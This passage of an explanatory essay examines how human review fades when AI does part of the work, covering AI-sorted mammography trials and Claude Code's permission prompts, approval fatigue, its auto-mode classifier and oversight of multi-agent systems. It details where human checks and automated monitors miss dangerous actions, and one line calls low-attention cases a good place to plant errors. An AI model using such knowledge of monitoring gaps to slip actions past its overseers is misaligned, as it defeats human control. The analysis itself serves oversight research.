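With AI, the radiologists did far fewer readings, and screening caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard but doesn't rule out a small increase. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer.

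Sorting may help partly because it makes cancers less rare in the images that get the most attention. In earlier studies of the same AI, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score of 10. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 20 mammograms with the top score would show a cancer, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the others would. The lower-scoring mammograms would be a good place to plant some errors, because the single radiologist who reads them will hardly ever see a cancer, so checking is most likely to fade there, and nobody reads them again.

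A better program doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as before. Many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram, and Lång and colleagues cite estimates that only 20–30% looked highly suspicious at the time. Still, if nobody read the images with low scores, any visible cancers in them would be missed.

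In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports using more reviewers where the risk is higher, not removing them from low-risk cases. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from the AI's marks.

### Keeping the program's opinion separate

Another way to divide the work is to let the program look for what people missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case the AI scored above a set level went to a discussion meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this better than conventional screening.

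The AI couldn't sway the first two readings, and its score could add a case to the meeting but not remove one. This arrangement saves no readings and adds cases to discuss. The people at the meeting may also give the AI's score too much weight. The arrangement suits work in which a missed error does serious harm, but an office that bought a program to reduce its staff is unlikely to choose it.

### AI agents that ask for approval too often

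Some of the clearest recent evidence of fading review comes from AI agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission each time. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

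Users could avoid permission requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, or by turning the requests off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. New users let the agent work without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

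Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. As with VioGén, this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped checking, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is much better evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports that the testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that checks each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands.

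In August 2026, Anthropic made this automatic checking the default for individual and team subscribers, while large organisations still had to opt in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change. Testers may also be less careful than people whose own files are at risk, but extra care would be unlikely to close a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, and it would be less useful if it also blocked many safe ones. Ghanem's work suggests that a checker built from the same kind of model as the agent may miss the same errors.

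Gomes and McPeak see the same problem as Anthropic. They describe a similar feature in the coding tool Cursor and write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, but The Decoder says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate doesn't measure what share of errors users catch, because people also interrupt an agent when they change their minds, and the figures don't show how many errors they missed.

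Monitoring also requires someone to be looking. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed. When many agents work together, even a full-time watcher may fall behind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures.

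Kai makes an exception for work that affects other teams and reviews each of those actions before it takes effect. Ghanem similarly proposes that a person should approve actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, if there is time for a proper review. The agent can take reversible, low-risk actions alone, while a person keeps the power to stop it and checks a sample afterwards. For example, the agent could delete a file that has a backup without approval, but not email a customer's private data. When there are many actions, Ghanem expects this rule to catch more errors than having a person approve every one, but nobody has tested that prediction directly.

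People may also review a few large decisions better than many small ones. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read the plans carefully. The rejection rate doesn't prove this, because plans may need changing more often. But a user who reads the plan can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task before it runs 50 commands, while the classifier checks the individual commands.
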